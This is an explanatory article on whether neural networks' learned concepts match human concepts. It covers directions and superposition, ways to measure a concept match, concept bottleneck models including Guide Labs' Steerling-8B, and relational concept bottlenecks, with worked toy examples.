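# Whether the concepts neural networks learn can be matched to human concepts

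## What it means for a network's concept to match a human one

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. What a network learns is stored in a large collection of unlabeled numbers. People, however, explain what they know using named concepts and the relations between them. For example, someone might identify a bird as a hummingbird because it is tiny, hovers and has a long thin bill. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what networks learn and why they behave as they do, need a way to connect the numbers to named concepts. Many hope that networks form concepts close to human ones, which researchers could then find. Others prefer to build networks that must use human concepts from the start. Both approaches need an account of what makes a network's concept the same as a person's.

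### Activations and directions

A neural network that names the species of a bird in a photograph consists of layers of simple computing units. Each unit computes one number from those in the previous layer, and the last layer gives a score for every species. An *activation* is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one photograph. If the layer has 512 units, the activation has 512 entries, and one can picture it as a point in 512-dimensional space.

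A *direction* is an arrow in that space along which some concept varies. In an example with only two units, "red throat" might lie along the arrow (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and a photograph might produce the activation (2, 1). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results measures how much red throat the activation contains: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Adding the arrow to the activation puts in more red throat, giving (2.6, 1.8) and raising the measurement to 3.0. If the network uses this direction, the scores of red-throated species should change too.

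The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks store concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces part of its appeal to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. In 2013 researchers found that the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. But this pattern did not hold consistently. GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

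The strong version of the hypothesis is that every concept a network uses is a direction, and the weak version is that some are. The strong version looks false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction can't capture. Many examples support the weak version, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is hard to refute, since a failure with one concept in one model doesn't rule out success with other concepts or models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

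Whether investigators find a direction also depends on which human concept they look for. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. The experimenters trained probes, small classifiers that predict a human label from activations. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones were only 62–75% accurate, while those trained to distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. The activations did encode the state of the board, but the experimenters had first tried the wrong pair of concepts.

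### More concepts than dimensions

A layer of 512 units can have at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but a bird classifier might benefit from thousands of concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

In the two-unit layer, "webbed feet" can lie along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to "red throat" along (0.6, 0.8), so neither concept affects the reading of the other. A third concept, "in flight", can't be at right angles to both in two dimensions. If it lies along (1, 0), a perched bird with a red throat and no webbed feet, whose activation is (0.6, 0.8), gets a reading of 0.6 for "in flight" when it should get zero. These errors shrink as the number of dimensions grows, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a great many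 directions nearly at right angles to one another.

The first unit in the toy layer responds to red throats, webbed feet and birds in flight, which are unrelated. Researchers call such a unit *polysemantic*, and they have found many in real networks. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, mentions one that responds to both cats and cars. Barez and colleagues warn against taking these units as proof of superposition. In the toy layer, the first unit already mixed two concepts before "in flight" was added. The layer then had as many dimensions as concepts, but the arrows were tilted away from the units.

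### Local, distributed, explicit and relational representations

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) began *Distributed Representations* with the most straightforward way to store things in a network, which is to use one computing element for each. They called this a *local representation*. In a bird classifier that worked this way, one unit would stand for "red throat", and only a red throat would activate it.

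In a *distributed representation*, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. The two-unit layer above is a very small example. Course slides from the University of Toronto define "distributed" as a many-to-many relationship between two types of representation, such as concepts and neurons, in response to the objection that every unit must stand for something and so must be local. On that definition, whether a representation is distributed depends on the list of concepts used. A unit that stands for "red throat or webbed feet or in flight" might count as local if the list included that combination as a single concept. Whether a unit seems a muddle therefore depends partly on the vocabulary people bring to it.

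An *explicit representation* gives each concept its own named slot, which the rest of the model uses as input. The builders of the bird classifier would add a layer with a slot labelled "red throat", train that slot on photographs that people had labelled, and compute the species from the slots. Concept bottleneck models work this way. *What's in the Bottle?* (2026), a survey of these models, cautions that their reasoning becomes transparent at the level of the concepts, but the computation that fills the slots can stay as complex as before. A unit in a trained network that happens to fire only for red throats is local but not explicit, because nobody named it and later layers might get the same information from other units.

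Slots alone do not show which concepts go together. If "red", "throat" and "bill" are all switched on, the bird may have a red throat or a red bill. A *relational representation* also states how concepts or objects are related, for example part-of(throat, bird) and colour(throat, red), which specifies that the throat is red. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) draws a similar contrast between concepts as points in a space and concepts as nodes in a relational structure such as a knowledge graph. Points in a space have relations too, since some lie closer together than others, but a reader has to work out what the distances mean.

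### What a concept is

Shani uses the usual definition in cognitive science, taken from the psychologist Gregory Murphy, in which a concept is a mental representation that lets people categorise objects, events and ideas. Such a concept supports generalisation and communication, and it stays stable across encounters and between people. This standard is hard for a direction in a bird classifier to meet. Barez and colleagues use a looser definition, in which a concept is any distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not people have a description for it.

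Common to both is a unit that sorts things into kinds and supports generalisation. A *human concept* is such a unit when people hold it, and a *machine concept* is such a unit when a network does. *Concept alignment* is agreement between the two, but people and networks can agree in different respects:

- **Cases.** The machine concept covers the same things as the human one. It is active for hummingbirds and for nothing else.
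- **Relations.** The machine concept stands to other machine concepts as the human one stands to other human concepts. Hummingbirds fall under birds and are more like swifts than like ostriches.
- **Role.** The network uses the machine concept to produce its output as a person would use the human one. A red throat counts in favour of certain species.

Räz traces the distinction between cases and relations to the logician Gottlob Frege. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes inferences such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. Two concepts can share an extension and still differ. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Babylonian astronomers who had two concepts of Venus without realising that both referred to one object.

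A network's concepts, too, can cover roughly the same cases as human concepts without having the same relations to each other. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) examined 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's activations from a few active items in a large learned dictionary. They used concepts that nest perfectly; for example, every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each concept, they picked the narrowest dictionary item that was active on at least 70% of its examples. Of the 58,104 nested pairs of concepts, 0.8% had dictionary items that were also nested. The 70% threshold is loose, and items that matched the concepts' cases perfectly would have been nested too. But even a perfect match would not have guaranteed other relations,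 such as which concepts are similar or which count as evidence for others.

Relations between concepts can also match where there are hardly any cases to compare. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) draws on brain scans of people reading single words. The pattern of brain activity for "celery" is closer to the one for "tomato" than to the one for "airplane". More generally, similarities between these patterns correlate highly with similarities between the same words in Word2Vec, a set of embeddings that a network learned from text. Yet Word2Vec could not pick celery out of a shopping basket, because it can take in only words.

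A probe might always tell correctly from the bird classifier's activations whether a bird is perched, even though perching plays no role in any species score. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the related technical point that a classifier may separate a concept's values with a straight boundary even though no consistent direction exists for manipulating the concept. Barez and colleagues therefore require that a feature, their word for the structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept, both predict the concept's presence and change the associated behaviour when altered.

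A unit can also have about the right role but respond to the wrong cases. For example, a unit might raise the score for "ruby-throated hummingbird" whenever it is active, just as seeing a red throat makes a birdwatcher more confident of that species, but respond equally to red plastic feeders. Nor would a match in role show that the network relates throats to birds in any way. A network can also match human concepts in their relations but not in their role. Its activations might group the species into families as a zoologist would, even though it computes its scores from the background of the photograph.

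### Measuring a match in cases

The easiest kind of match to measure is the overlap between the cases the network's concept covers and those the human concept covers. Suppose that a unit in an image network is active on 90 of 100 photographs of dogs and on 60 of 900 photographs of other things. Its *recall*, the share of dog photographs that activate it, is 90/100 = 0.90. Its *precision*, the share of the photographs activating it that show dogs, is 90/150 = 0.60. *Intersection over union* divides the number of photographs that show dogs and activate the unit by the number that do either or both, which gives 90 / (90 + 10 + 60) = 0.56.

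How well a unit matches the label "dog" depends on the measure and on the photographs used to test it. Suppose a unit fires on 90 of 100 dog photographs and on 60 of 900 others. It agrees with the label on 930 of the 1,000 photographs, but a unit that never fires would agree on 900. If the same 100 dog photographs were mixed with 9,900 others and the rate of false alarms stayed the same, the unit would fire wrongly 660 times. Recall would stay at 0.90, but precision would fall from 0.60 to about 0.12 and overlap from 0.56 to about 0.12, even though the network had not changed.

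The labels can also be wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes what a concept refers to from how a person applies it. Someone who believes arthritis can occur in muscles still has a concept of arthritis but misapplies it. Labels record how people applied a concept, so some disagreements between a unit and the labels may come from labellers' mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues replace the single score with grades. They treat a human concept as a set of data points and compare it with the region in which a unit, their term for one neuron of the autoencoder or several together, is active.

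- **Detection:** the unit covers the concept, so that no observed example falls outside it.
- **Separation:** the unit covers the concept and, among the observed data, nothing else.
- **Approximation:** the unit fits the concept tightly over the whole space, including regions where no observed data lie.

Strictly speaking, the dog unit fails even detection, because it misses ten dogs. A unit that fires on every photograph detects dogs, but it also detects cats and teapots, so detection alone means little. The difference between separation and approximation matters more for inspection. Räz describes an image network that seemed to have learned "airplane" while learning to recognise airfields and hangars, and remarks that such a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. If every shiny tube in the test photographs is a plane, the unit separates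 planes from everything else, and the difference shows only when someone tests the network on a shiny tube that isn't a plane.

Approximating a human concept only means responding to roughly the same cases, and a unit could do that without affecting the network's output. Someone inspecting a network needs to know which cases its concepts cover, how they relate to each other, and what effect they have. Can people find this information in a distributed representation well enough to rely on it, or is a network easier to inspect when its builders give it explicit, related concepts from the start?

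## The case for building named concepts into the model

One way to match a network's concepts to human ones is to choose the concepts before training and give each one a slot. The builders then know which slot holds a concept such as "red throat" and don't have to search the activations for it.

### Found or designed

Shani makes this case for language models in a position paper from July 2026. She argues that researchers currently discover concepts in these models after training, and that nothing in the architecture ensures those concepts will be stable, combine sensibly or fit the way people organise the world. She points to studies that trained sparse autoencoders several times from different random starting points and found that only a fraction of the features appeared consistently, whereas human concepts are supposed to be more stable. She wants designers to treat concepts as a basic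 design choice, like the attention mechanism, instead of hoping that they emerge.

Her scheme has two axes. One is where the conceptual structure comes from. It can be *internally induced*, meaning that it comes from the model's own representations, or *externally grounded* in something people made, such as a knowledge graph. Internal structure keeps the flexibility of neural learning, while external structure should be easier to interpret. The other axis is the stage at which the structure enters:

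- **Objective.** The model learns to predict a concept that several wordings share, instead of one particular next word.
- **Architecture.** The model contains explicit concept slots, or layers that take in a knowledge graph.
- **Inference.** A procedure uses concepts to guide the finished model while it generates text.
- **Post-hoc interpretation.** Researchers recover concepts from a trained model, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

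Each stage has a drawback. Changing the objective is fairly easy but leaves the architecture opaque. Changing the architecture lets people address and edit concepts directly but requires rebuilding the model. Guidance at inference slows generation. Post-hoc interpretation requires no changes to the model, but in Shani's view it gives the weakest guarantee that what researchers find is actually in the model.

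She concedes that this approach has several problems. Giving concepts their own slots doesn't ensure that they combine by reusable rules, as human concepts do. Researchers also lack a test that separates a concept the model represents from a feature that merely correlates with the slot, and they lack it for designed concepts as much as for found ones. Someone has to decide whose concepts go in, and fixing the list too early may keep the model from learning distinctions it otherwise would. There is also no shared benchmark for comparing designs. Her paper describes the options but contains no experiments, so the strength of the case depends on models that people have built.

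### The concept bottleneck model

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues set out the standard architecture for building named concepts into a model. A concept predictor turns the input *x* into a list of concept scores *c*, and a label predictor then turns those scores into the output *y*. When the model identifies a bird from a photograph, for example, the label predictor receives only the scores, not the photograph.

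Suppose that a bottleneck model decides whether a photograph shows a gull, using three concepts that it scores from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The label predictor adds them up into a raw score, or *logit*:

logit = 2 × white underparts + 1.5 × hooked bill − 3 × red breast − 1

For one photograph the concept scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the logit is 1.8 + 1.2 − 2.1 − 1 = −0.1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), turns this into a probability of 0.48 for "gull", slightly below one half.

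Anyone can see from the sum that the "red breast" score caused the low probability. A birdwatcher notices in the photograph that the red is only evening light on white feathers, and changes that score from 0.7 to 0. The logit rises to 2.0 and the probability to 0.88. This correction is called an *intervention*, and it is the main practical attraction of the design. It works only if the birdwatcher knows the right value and the concept is on the list. It also applies only to this photograph, and the concept predictor will probably make the same mistake on others taken in evening light.

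Training uses two losses, which are measures of error that the training process tries to reduce. The *concept loss* compares the concept scores with labels that people supplied. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In the gull example this comes to 0.11 for white underparts, 0.22 for hooked bill and 1.20 for red breast, or 1.53 altogether. The *label loss* does the same for the final answer, and here it is 0.74. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using the two losses:

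- **Independent training.** The builders train the concept predictor on photographs and the label predictor on the true concept values, and connect them only afterwards. The label predictor has then seen nothing but clean zeros and ones, and may cope badly with a score of 0.7.
- **Sequential training.** The builders train the concept predictor first and then train the label predictor on its scores. The label predictor can learn to allow for typical mistakes, such as seeing red breasts at sunset.
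- **Joint training.** The builders train both parts at once on the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a number they choose. With λ = 1 the total for the gull photograph is about 2.28.

In joint training, the label loss also shapes the concept scores. If λ, the weight on the concept loss, is low, training can make the network less accurate about bills but more accurate about species. The "hooked bill" score may then start to carry other information that helps identify gulls. Researchers call this leakage. Independent training keeps the label loss from affecting the concept scores. It also suits interventions, because the label predictor is trained on true concept values, the same kind of value a birdwatcher enters when correcting a score.

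### Paying for the labels

All three methods need a label for every concept on every training example. For 10,000 photographs and 100 concepts, that is a million judgements, some of which only an ornithologist could make.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) reduces the work by starting from a network that has already been trained. The method uses a modest set of examples with and without each concept to find a direction for that concept in the network's activations. It then measures every photograph along these directions and trains a simple classifier on the measurements. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for human concept labels. A language model generates the list of concepts for each class, and a second model, trained on images and their captions, scores how well each concept fits each photograph.

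These methods save labour but lose some of the bottleneck's appeal. The post-hoc version still relies on finding a direction for "hooked bill" in a network that was never required to learn one. The label-free version replaces a person's judgement of what counts as a hooked bill with a captioning model's output. In both cases, somebody still has to check that the slot represents the concept it is named after.

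Compiling a list of concepts is a problem for language models, because a general model needs concepts for almost everything people write about. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, reviewed the available lists in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). One, which ChatGPT helped to define, was used to sort news articles into categories such as world, sport and business. Another contained 40,000 frequent words, but single words miss ideas such as "ranked-choice ballot counting". The company decided to make its own list.

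### Atlas and its human study

The company calls its labelling system Atlas. Its builders sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million passages, most of them about 150 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). An open language model, Mistral Small, gave each passage 10 to 15 short tags for features such as its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags, with a lot of overlap.

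The builders then grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. They threw out about 17,000 clusters that the language model rated as incoherent, had the model write a name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts, including "Fire behavior and resistance" and "Careers in sales and support". They added short lists of concepts for tone, demographic references and alignment, which brought the total to 33,732. Finally, they trained a smaller network to assign these concepts to passages and ran it over the whole training corpus of about 11 billion passages.

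Machines both wrote the list and applied it, and the quality of the labels is an open question. Guide Labs had a language model rate the labels on a scale where 1 means the concept is absent, 2 means it is weakly or tangentially present, and 3 means it is moderately present. The labels averaged 2.94 on passages that the labelling network had not seen in training. Guide Labs counts any score of 2 or more as a success, which is generous. People who rated small samples at earlier stages of the pipeline gave scores about 0.4 higher than the language model did, so the true quality may be somewhat better.

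A language model can also generate a plausible name for a meaningless cluster, and another language model may well rate that name as accurate. Guide Labs therefore ran a study with people. For each concept, the experimenters listed words that were unusually common in the passages with that label. They measured this by *lift*, a word's frequency in those passages divided by its frequency overall. If "plumage" made up one word in 1,000 in passages about birds and one in 100,000 overall, its lift would be 100.

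In the first phase, nine annotators saw only the word lists for 100 concepts. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. They rated 55% of the lists at 4 or 5 and 17% at 1 or 2, with an average of 3.52. (These are shares of 303 responses, since several people rated most concepts.) In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written them:

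| Name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas name | 3.98 |
| Name written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Name of a neighbouring concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the names suit the word lists, since annotators clearly preferred them to near misses. But the sample is small, and many of the lists weren't very coherent. More importantly, the study tested the library, not the language model. Annotators judged words from the training text, so they would have given the same answers if Guide Labs had never trained a model on it.

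### How Steerling-8B uses the concepts

The model that Guide Labs trained on this text is Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. It is a *diffusion* language model: it fills in masked tokens within a block of text, where most language models write one token after another. As in other models, a long stack of layers turns the text into an activation at each position, which the developers call the *hidden state*. Most models compute the scores for possible words directly from the hidden state. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

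hidden state = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The *known* concepts are the 33,732 from Atlas. The 101,196 *discovered* concepts are unlabeled slots that the model can fill with any useful patterns. The *residual* is whatever the concepts don't reproduce. The model multiplies each concept's activation, which is between 0 and 1, by that concept's vector and adds up the results.

A toy example with a two-number hidden state, (1.2, 1.6), shows how a word gets its score, or logit. A known concept, "seabirds", has activation 0.5 and vector (2, 1), so it supplies (1, 0.5). A discovered concept with activation 0.25 and vector (0, 4) supplies (0, 1). That leaves a residual of (0.2, 0.1). If the output weights for the word "gull" are (1, 2), then "seabirds" adds 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 to its logit, the discovered concept adds 2.0 and the residual adds 0.4, for a total of 4.4. These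 contributions are exact because the model computes the logit from the concepts using only multiplication and addition.

The slots get their meaning from training. The Atlas labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its activations for a concept across all the tokens in a passage. If the activations for "seabirds" at three tokens are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the combined probability that the passage contains the concept is 1 − (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.71, and the concept loss compares this with the label. One strong activation is enough to make the combined probability high, so the model can learn which words express the concept without labels for individual words. Other losses train the discovered concepts to reproduce what the known ones don't capture and penalise overlap between the two groups.

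Guide Labs also borrowed from independent training. At the start, the model computes its output from the labelled concepts, then gradually switches to using its own predictions. In small trial models, when the developers kept the labelled concepts in use half of the time, the match between the concepts' vectors and their names reached about 3.7 on a five-point scale. When they phased the labels out completely during the main training run, the match stalled near 2.6, although the models performed equally well on language tasks.

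### How much of a prediction goes through named concepts

Guide Labs tracks four measures of interpretability, including concept loss, independence loss and alignment. Concept loss measures how well the model detects the known concepts, and Steerling-8B scores 0.002. A model could also get a low loss by giving every concept a very low probability, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. Independence loss measures overlap between known and discovered concepts. Steerling-8B scores 1.55, where zero would mean no linear relationship. For alignment, a language model is given the words that a concept's vector promotes most and rates from 1 to 5 how well they fit the concept's name. The average was 3.77, between "partially" and "mostly".

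The remaining measure, concept contribution, comes closest to measuring how much of each prediction comes from the concepts. It adds up the absolute values of the three contributions to a word's logit and takes the fraction from known and discovered concepts. In the toy example this is 4.0/4.4, or 0.91. For Steerling-8B the average is 0.876, which leaves 0.124 for the residual.

Guide Labs gives only this combined figure for the two kinds of concept, so readers can't tell how much of the 88% comes from concepts that had names before training. In the toy example, the result would still be 0.91 if "seabirds" contributed 0.1 and the discovered concept 3.9. At any position in the text, the finished model uses at most 32 known concepts and 128 discovered ones.

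People can try to name the discovered concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) does so by listing the words that each vector favours. The discovered concepts include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. On a coherence score that the developers computed from the model's representations, known concepts cluster around 0.35–0.45 and discovered ones around 0.20–0.30, though the ranges overlap. A language model rated both kinds as similarly crisp and useful. But Shani wanted to move away from naming patterns after training, and three-quarters of the concept slots in Steerling-8B have to be named that way.

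Another difficulty is that the residual lets information that isn't in the concept scores reach Steerling-8B's output, which can't happen in the kind of model Koh and colleagues built. The residual is defined as the hidden state minus the concepts, so the three parts add up exactly to the original hidden state. The developers discourage this bypass by randomly switching off the residual during training, and the figure of 0.124 suggests that this has some effect, but the concepts are still not a strict bottleneck.

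### What built-in concepts cost

Guide Labs tried a strict version without the residual, on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at around 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gets 25%, so the strict model lost nearly half of its margin over chance, and the developers put the residual back.

Their earlier paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), was more optimistic. It described a design whose formula has no residual and reported that models with and without concepts performed almost equally on five benchmarks. The accounts may differ because the later design compresses the discovered concepts' vectors to save memory, which makes it harder for the concepts to reproduce the hidden state by themselves.

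For the version with a residual, the main evidence on how the concept module affects performance comes from scaling runs. Guide Labs trained diffusion models and ordinary next-word models of many sizes, with and without the module, and concluded that it raises loss by a small, fixed amount at every scale. Taken literally, however, the fitted curves imply that models with concepts improve faster and eventually overtake the others. Loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, and for next-word models the exponent was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For diffusion models it was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. Guide Labs suspects that the smallest models distort the fit, because the concept module holds back their performance and makes up as much as 89% of their parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B.

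The range of computation is also narrower than the three orders of magnitude Guide Labs describes. Its targets for the concept models run from 10^19 to 3.09 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10^22, about 250 times the largest target. The better of two extrapolations predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. The prediction was respectable, but it is evidence of how well a concept model scales, not of how much better an ordinary model would have done with the same training.

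Guide Labs also says that interpretability improves as models grow. In the smaller runs, all four measures improved with more computation, although the fitted curves explain only about 50–73% of the variation. Steerling-8B scored slightly below the forecast on two measures, with a concept contribution of 0.876 against a predicted 0.919 and an alignment of 3.77 against 3.87. It beat the forecast for independence. The December 2025 account, which used a different measure, reported that concept detection stayed flat across model sizes.

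The full-size model, Steerling-8B, is compared with six models from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while the others range from 48.2 (LLaMA2 7B) to 67.3 (OLMo 2 7B), with a mean of 57.8. The average gap is about 10%, as Guide Labs says, but Steerling-8B trails the best model by 15.7 points, and all six are small models from 2023 to early 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Steerling-8B scores 46.4 and OLMo 2 scores 63.7. Some of the deficit must come from using less computation in training, and some from mistakes that Guide Labs reports, such as masking too much of the text late in training. Only an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, could show how much comes from the concepts.

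### Interventions and outside checks

Editing a concept in Steerling-8B proved harder than correcting "red breast" in the gull example. The developers' usual method adds a concept's vector to the hidden state at several layers while the model generates text. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active, however strongly the developers applied the vector. A language model scored the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept and for quality. Steering scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, which was better overall. Training the model further to respond to steering raised steering's combined score from 1.02 to 1.15, about level with the 1.16 that prompting had scored before the extra training.

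These are all the developer's own results. Guide Labs released the model without its training code, so outsiders can't readily repeat the scaling runs or train the ordinary twin. They can experiment on the finished model, however. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes an outside study that replaced the model's concept activations with chosen values and also tested other methods on an ordinary language model. It concludes overall that such methods cannot correct language models' errors. The study bears on how useful interventions are, but doesn't address the claims about performance or the human study. Its findings on Steerling-8B need some care, because it describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, whereas Guide Labs counts 8% of them under medicine.

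In a LessWrong discussion of *Steerling-8B*, a commenter objected that training a model to make its activations agree with labels could make it look interpretable without giving the labeled concepts any real effect on its decisions. This is too pessimistic about the last step of the computation, where each concept's contribution to a word's score can be calculated directly. The objection is stronger for the earlier layers, which set the activations and may determine the word first, then activate plausible concepts to match.

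The last step is also limited because its arithmetic doesn't use the hierarchy among concepts. Guide Labs sorted its concepts into about 2,600 headings of the Library of Congress Classification, which places algebra and geometry under mathematics and mathematics under science. But in the concept module, each active concept adds its own amount to the logit, and the sum doesn't reflect that a gull is a kind of seabird.

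## The case for explicit relations between concepts

Adding up the scores of named concepts works when the answer depends only on the object in view, but many answers depend on how several objects are related. Bart Simpson is a US citizen because his father Homer is one, and Bart's own features, such as his spiky hair, don't explain that. Some researchers therefore want models to represent relations explicitly, as in parent(Homer, Bart), as well as concepts.

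People can follow a rule over named relations and check it piece by piece. For example, if the rule is "a person is a US citizen if one of their parents is", someone who doubts that Bart is a citizen can look up who his parents are and whether either of them is a citizen. Such a rule also carries over to new objects. It doesn't mention Bart or Homer, so it works for families outside the training data, whereas a weight for the concept "son of Homer" is useful only for Homer's family. Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, connect this argument to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who holds that AI systems should be able to manipulate relations between variables and to tell individuals from classes.

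### How a relational bottleneck reaches a conclusion

An ordinary concept bottleneck model takes in one object at a time, so it cannot represent a concept that involves two. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to score *atoms*. An atom is a concept together with the objects it applies to, such as US(Homer) or parent(Homer, Bart).

For the citizenship example, the builders supply a template: predict US(v) from US(u) and parent(u, v), where u and v are placeholders for people. Suppose the data cover Bart, Homer and Willie, the school's groundskeeper. The model then works in four steps:

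1. A neural network scores every atom from the features of the people in it, for example their photographs.
2. The model puts Bart in place of v and tries each of the three people in place of u.
3. For each candidate, it combines the two atoms into one score. If the rule is "both must be true", it can take the lower of the two.
4. It keeps the highest score among the candidates.

With some invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

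| Candidate u | US(u) | parent(u, Bart) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willie | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Homer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bart | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The result for US(Bart) is 0.8. Taking the highest score corresponds to "there exists" in logic, since one suitable parent is enough. An average would give 0.3, because it would include the lower scores for Willie and Bart as well as Homer's. The model can also repeat the procedure with the new scores as inputs, so that citizenship passes from Bart's grandfather Abe to Homer and then to Bart.

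How much of this a person can read depends on the part that combines the atoms in the third step. It can be a weighted sum, an opaque network or a *deep concept reasoner*, which builds a logical rule for each case. The reasoner selects its rule using the atoms' embeddings, so people can read the rule the model applied but can't tell why the network selected it.

### What the experiments tested

Barbiero and colleagues built two small datasets in which relations matter. In one, the model sees the hand signs of players in rock-paper-scissors and predicts who wins. In the other, it sees disks on a tower, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and predicts whether each disk is in a proper position. The scores below run from 50 for guessing to 100 for perfect discrimination:

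| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one object at a time | 64.5 | 54.4 |
| Plain bottleneck with a weighted sum | 54.7 | 51.0 |
| Relational network without named concepts | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Relational bottleneck with a weighted sum | 51.0 | 100.0 |
| Relational bottleneck with logical rules | 98.8 | 100.0 |

The plain bottleneck was bound to fail because it had access to only one hand, which isn't enough to determine who won at rock-paper-scissors. The ordinary network failed for the same reason, while the relational network succeeded without naming any concepts. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from access to both hands. Even with both hands, a weighted sum can't solve the game, because paper beats rock but loses to scissors, so no fixed weight for paper is right.

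A fairer test compares the design with relational networks that have no named concepts. On three datasets of scientific papers that cite one another, the version with logical rules was within two percentage points of a graph network, ahead on two and behind on one. Another test, about where countries are located, was scored by averaging one divided by the rank the model gave the right answer, then multiplying by 100. The version with rules scored 98.3 against 91.6 on one form of this test and 92.2 against 87.9 on another. Within the same architecture, readable rules did about as well as an opaque predictor, scoring 47 against 49 by the same measure on one large knowledge graph and tying at 35 on another.

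The rules also carried over fairly well to new objects. After training on towers of three disks, the relational models scored close to 100 on new towers of three and about 85 on towers of seven. A "flat" bottleneck, which feeds every atom about every disk into one predictor, failed as soon as a tower had a fourth disk, because its input has a fixed size.

To test interventions, the experimenters added enough noise to the inputs to make about half of the concept predictions wrong, then corrected the predictions by hand. The score of the version with logical rules rose from about 50 to 100 on both tasks, although they corrected its rules as well as its concepts. Plain bottlenecks stayed between 48 and 60 even when all their concepts were correct.

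Many of the learned rules make sense. For example, a player wins with paper if another player shows rock. But one of the two rules printed for the Tower of Hanoi requires each of two disks to lie on top of the other, and one disk to be both larger and smaller than another. No tower meets those conditions, so either the rule is useless or its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. A person can at least notice the contradiction in the rule, which would be much harder to spot in a table of weights.

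These experiments support the claim about new objects, but none of them asked people to inspect both a relational and a non-relational model of the same task. The claim that people find explicit relations easier to follow is based on how the rules look and on corrections the experimenters made themselves.

### Links between the concepts

The model's builders supplied the template for citizenship, and they need a template for every relation they want the model to use. In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025) let the model learn how its concepts are connected. The links are between concepts in a single image, such as whiskers and tail, rather than between two objects. The model stores one number for the strength of the link between each pair of concepts, and uses the same numbers for every image. Before it predicts a label, it mixes each concept's score with the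 scores of the concepts linked to it.

Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 0.8 for "whiskers" but only 0.2 for "tail", because the cat is sitting on its tail. If the link between the two has strength 0.5, the mixing formula gives each concept two-thirds of its own score and one-third of the other's. "Tail" rises to 0.4 and "whiskers" falls to 0.6. (The real model then applies a non-linear function and repeats the mixing in three layers, each with its own table.)

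The model learns the links between concepts without labels for them. Training favours tables whose mixed scores match their source image better than they match other images, and it penalises strong links so that few remain. Xu and colleagues report an average improvement of 1–2% across eight datasets, in both classification and interventions.

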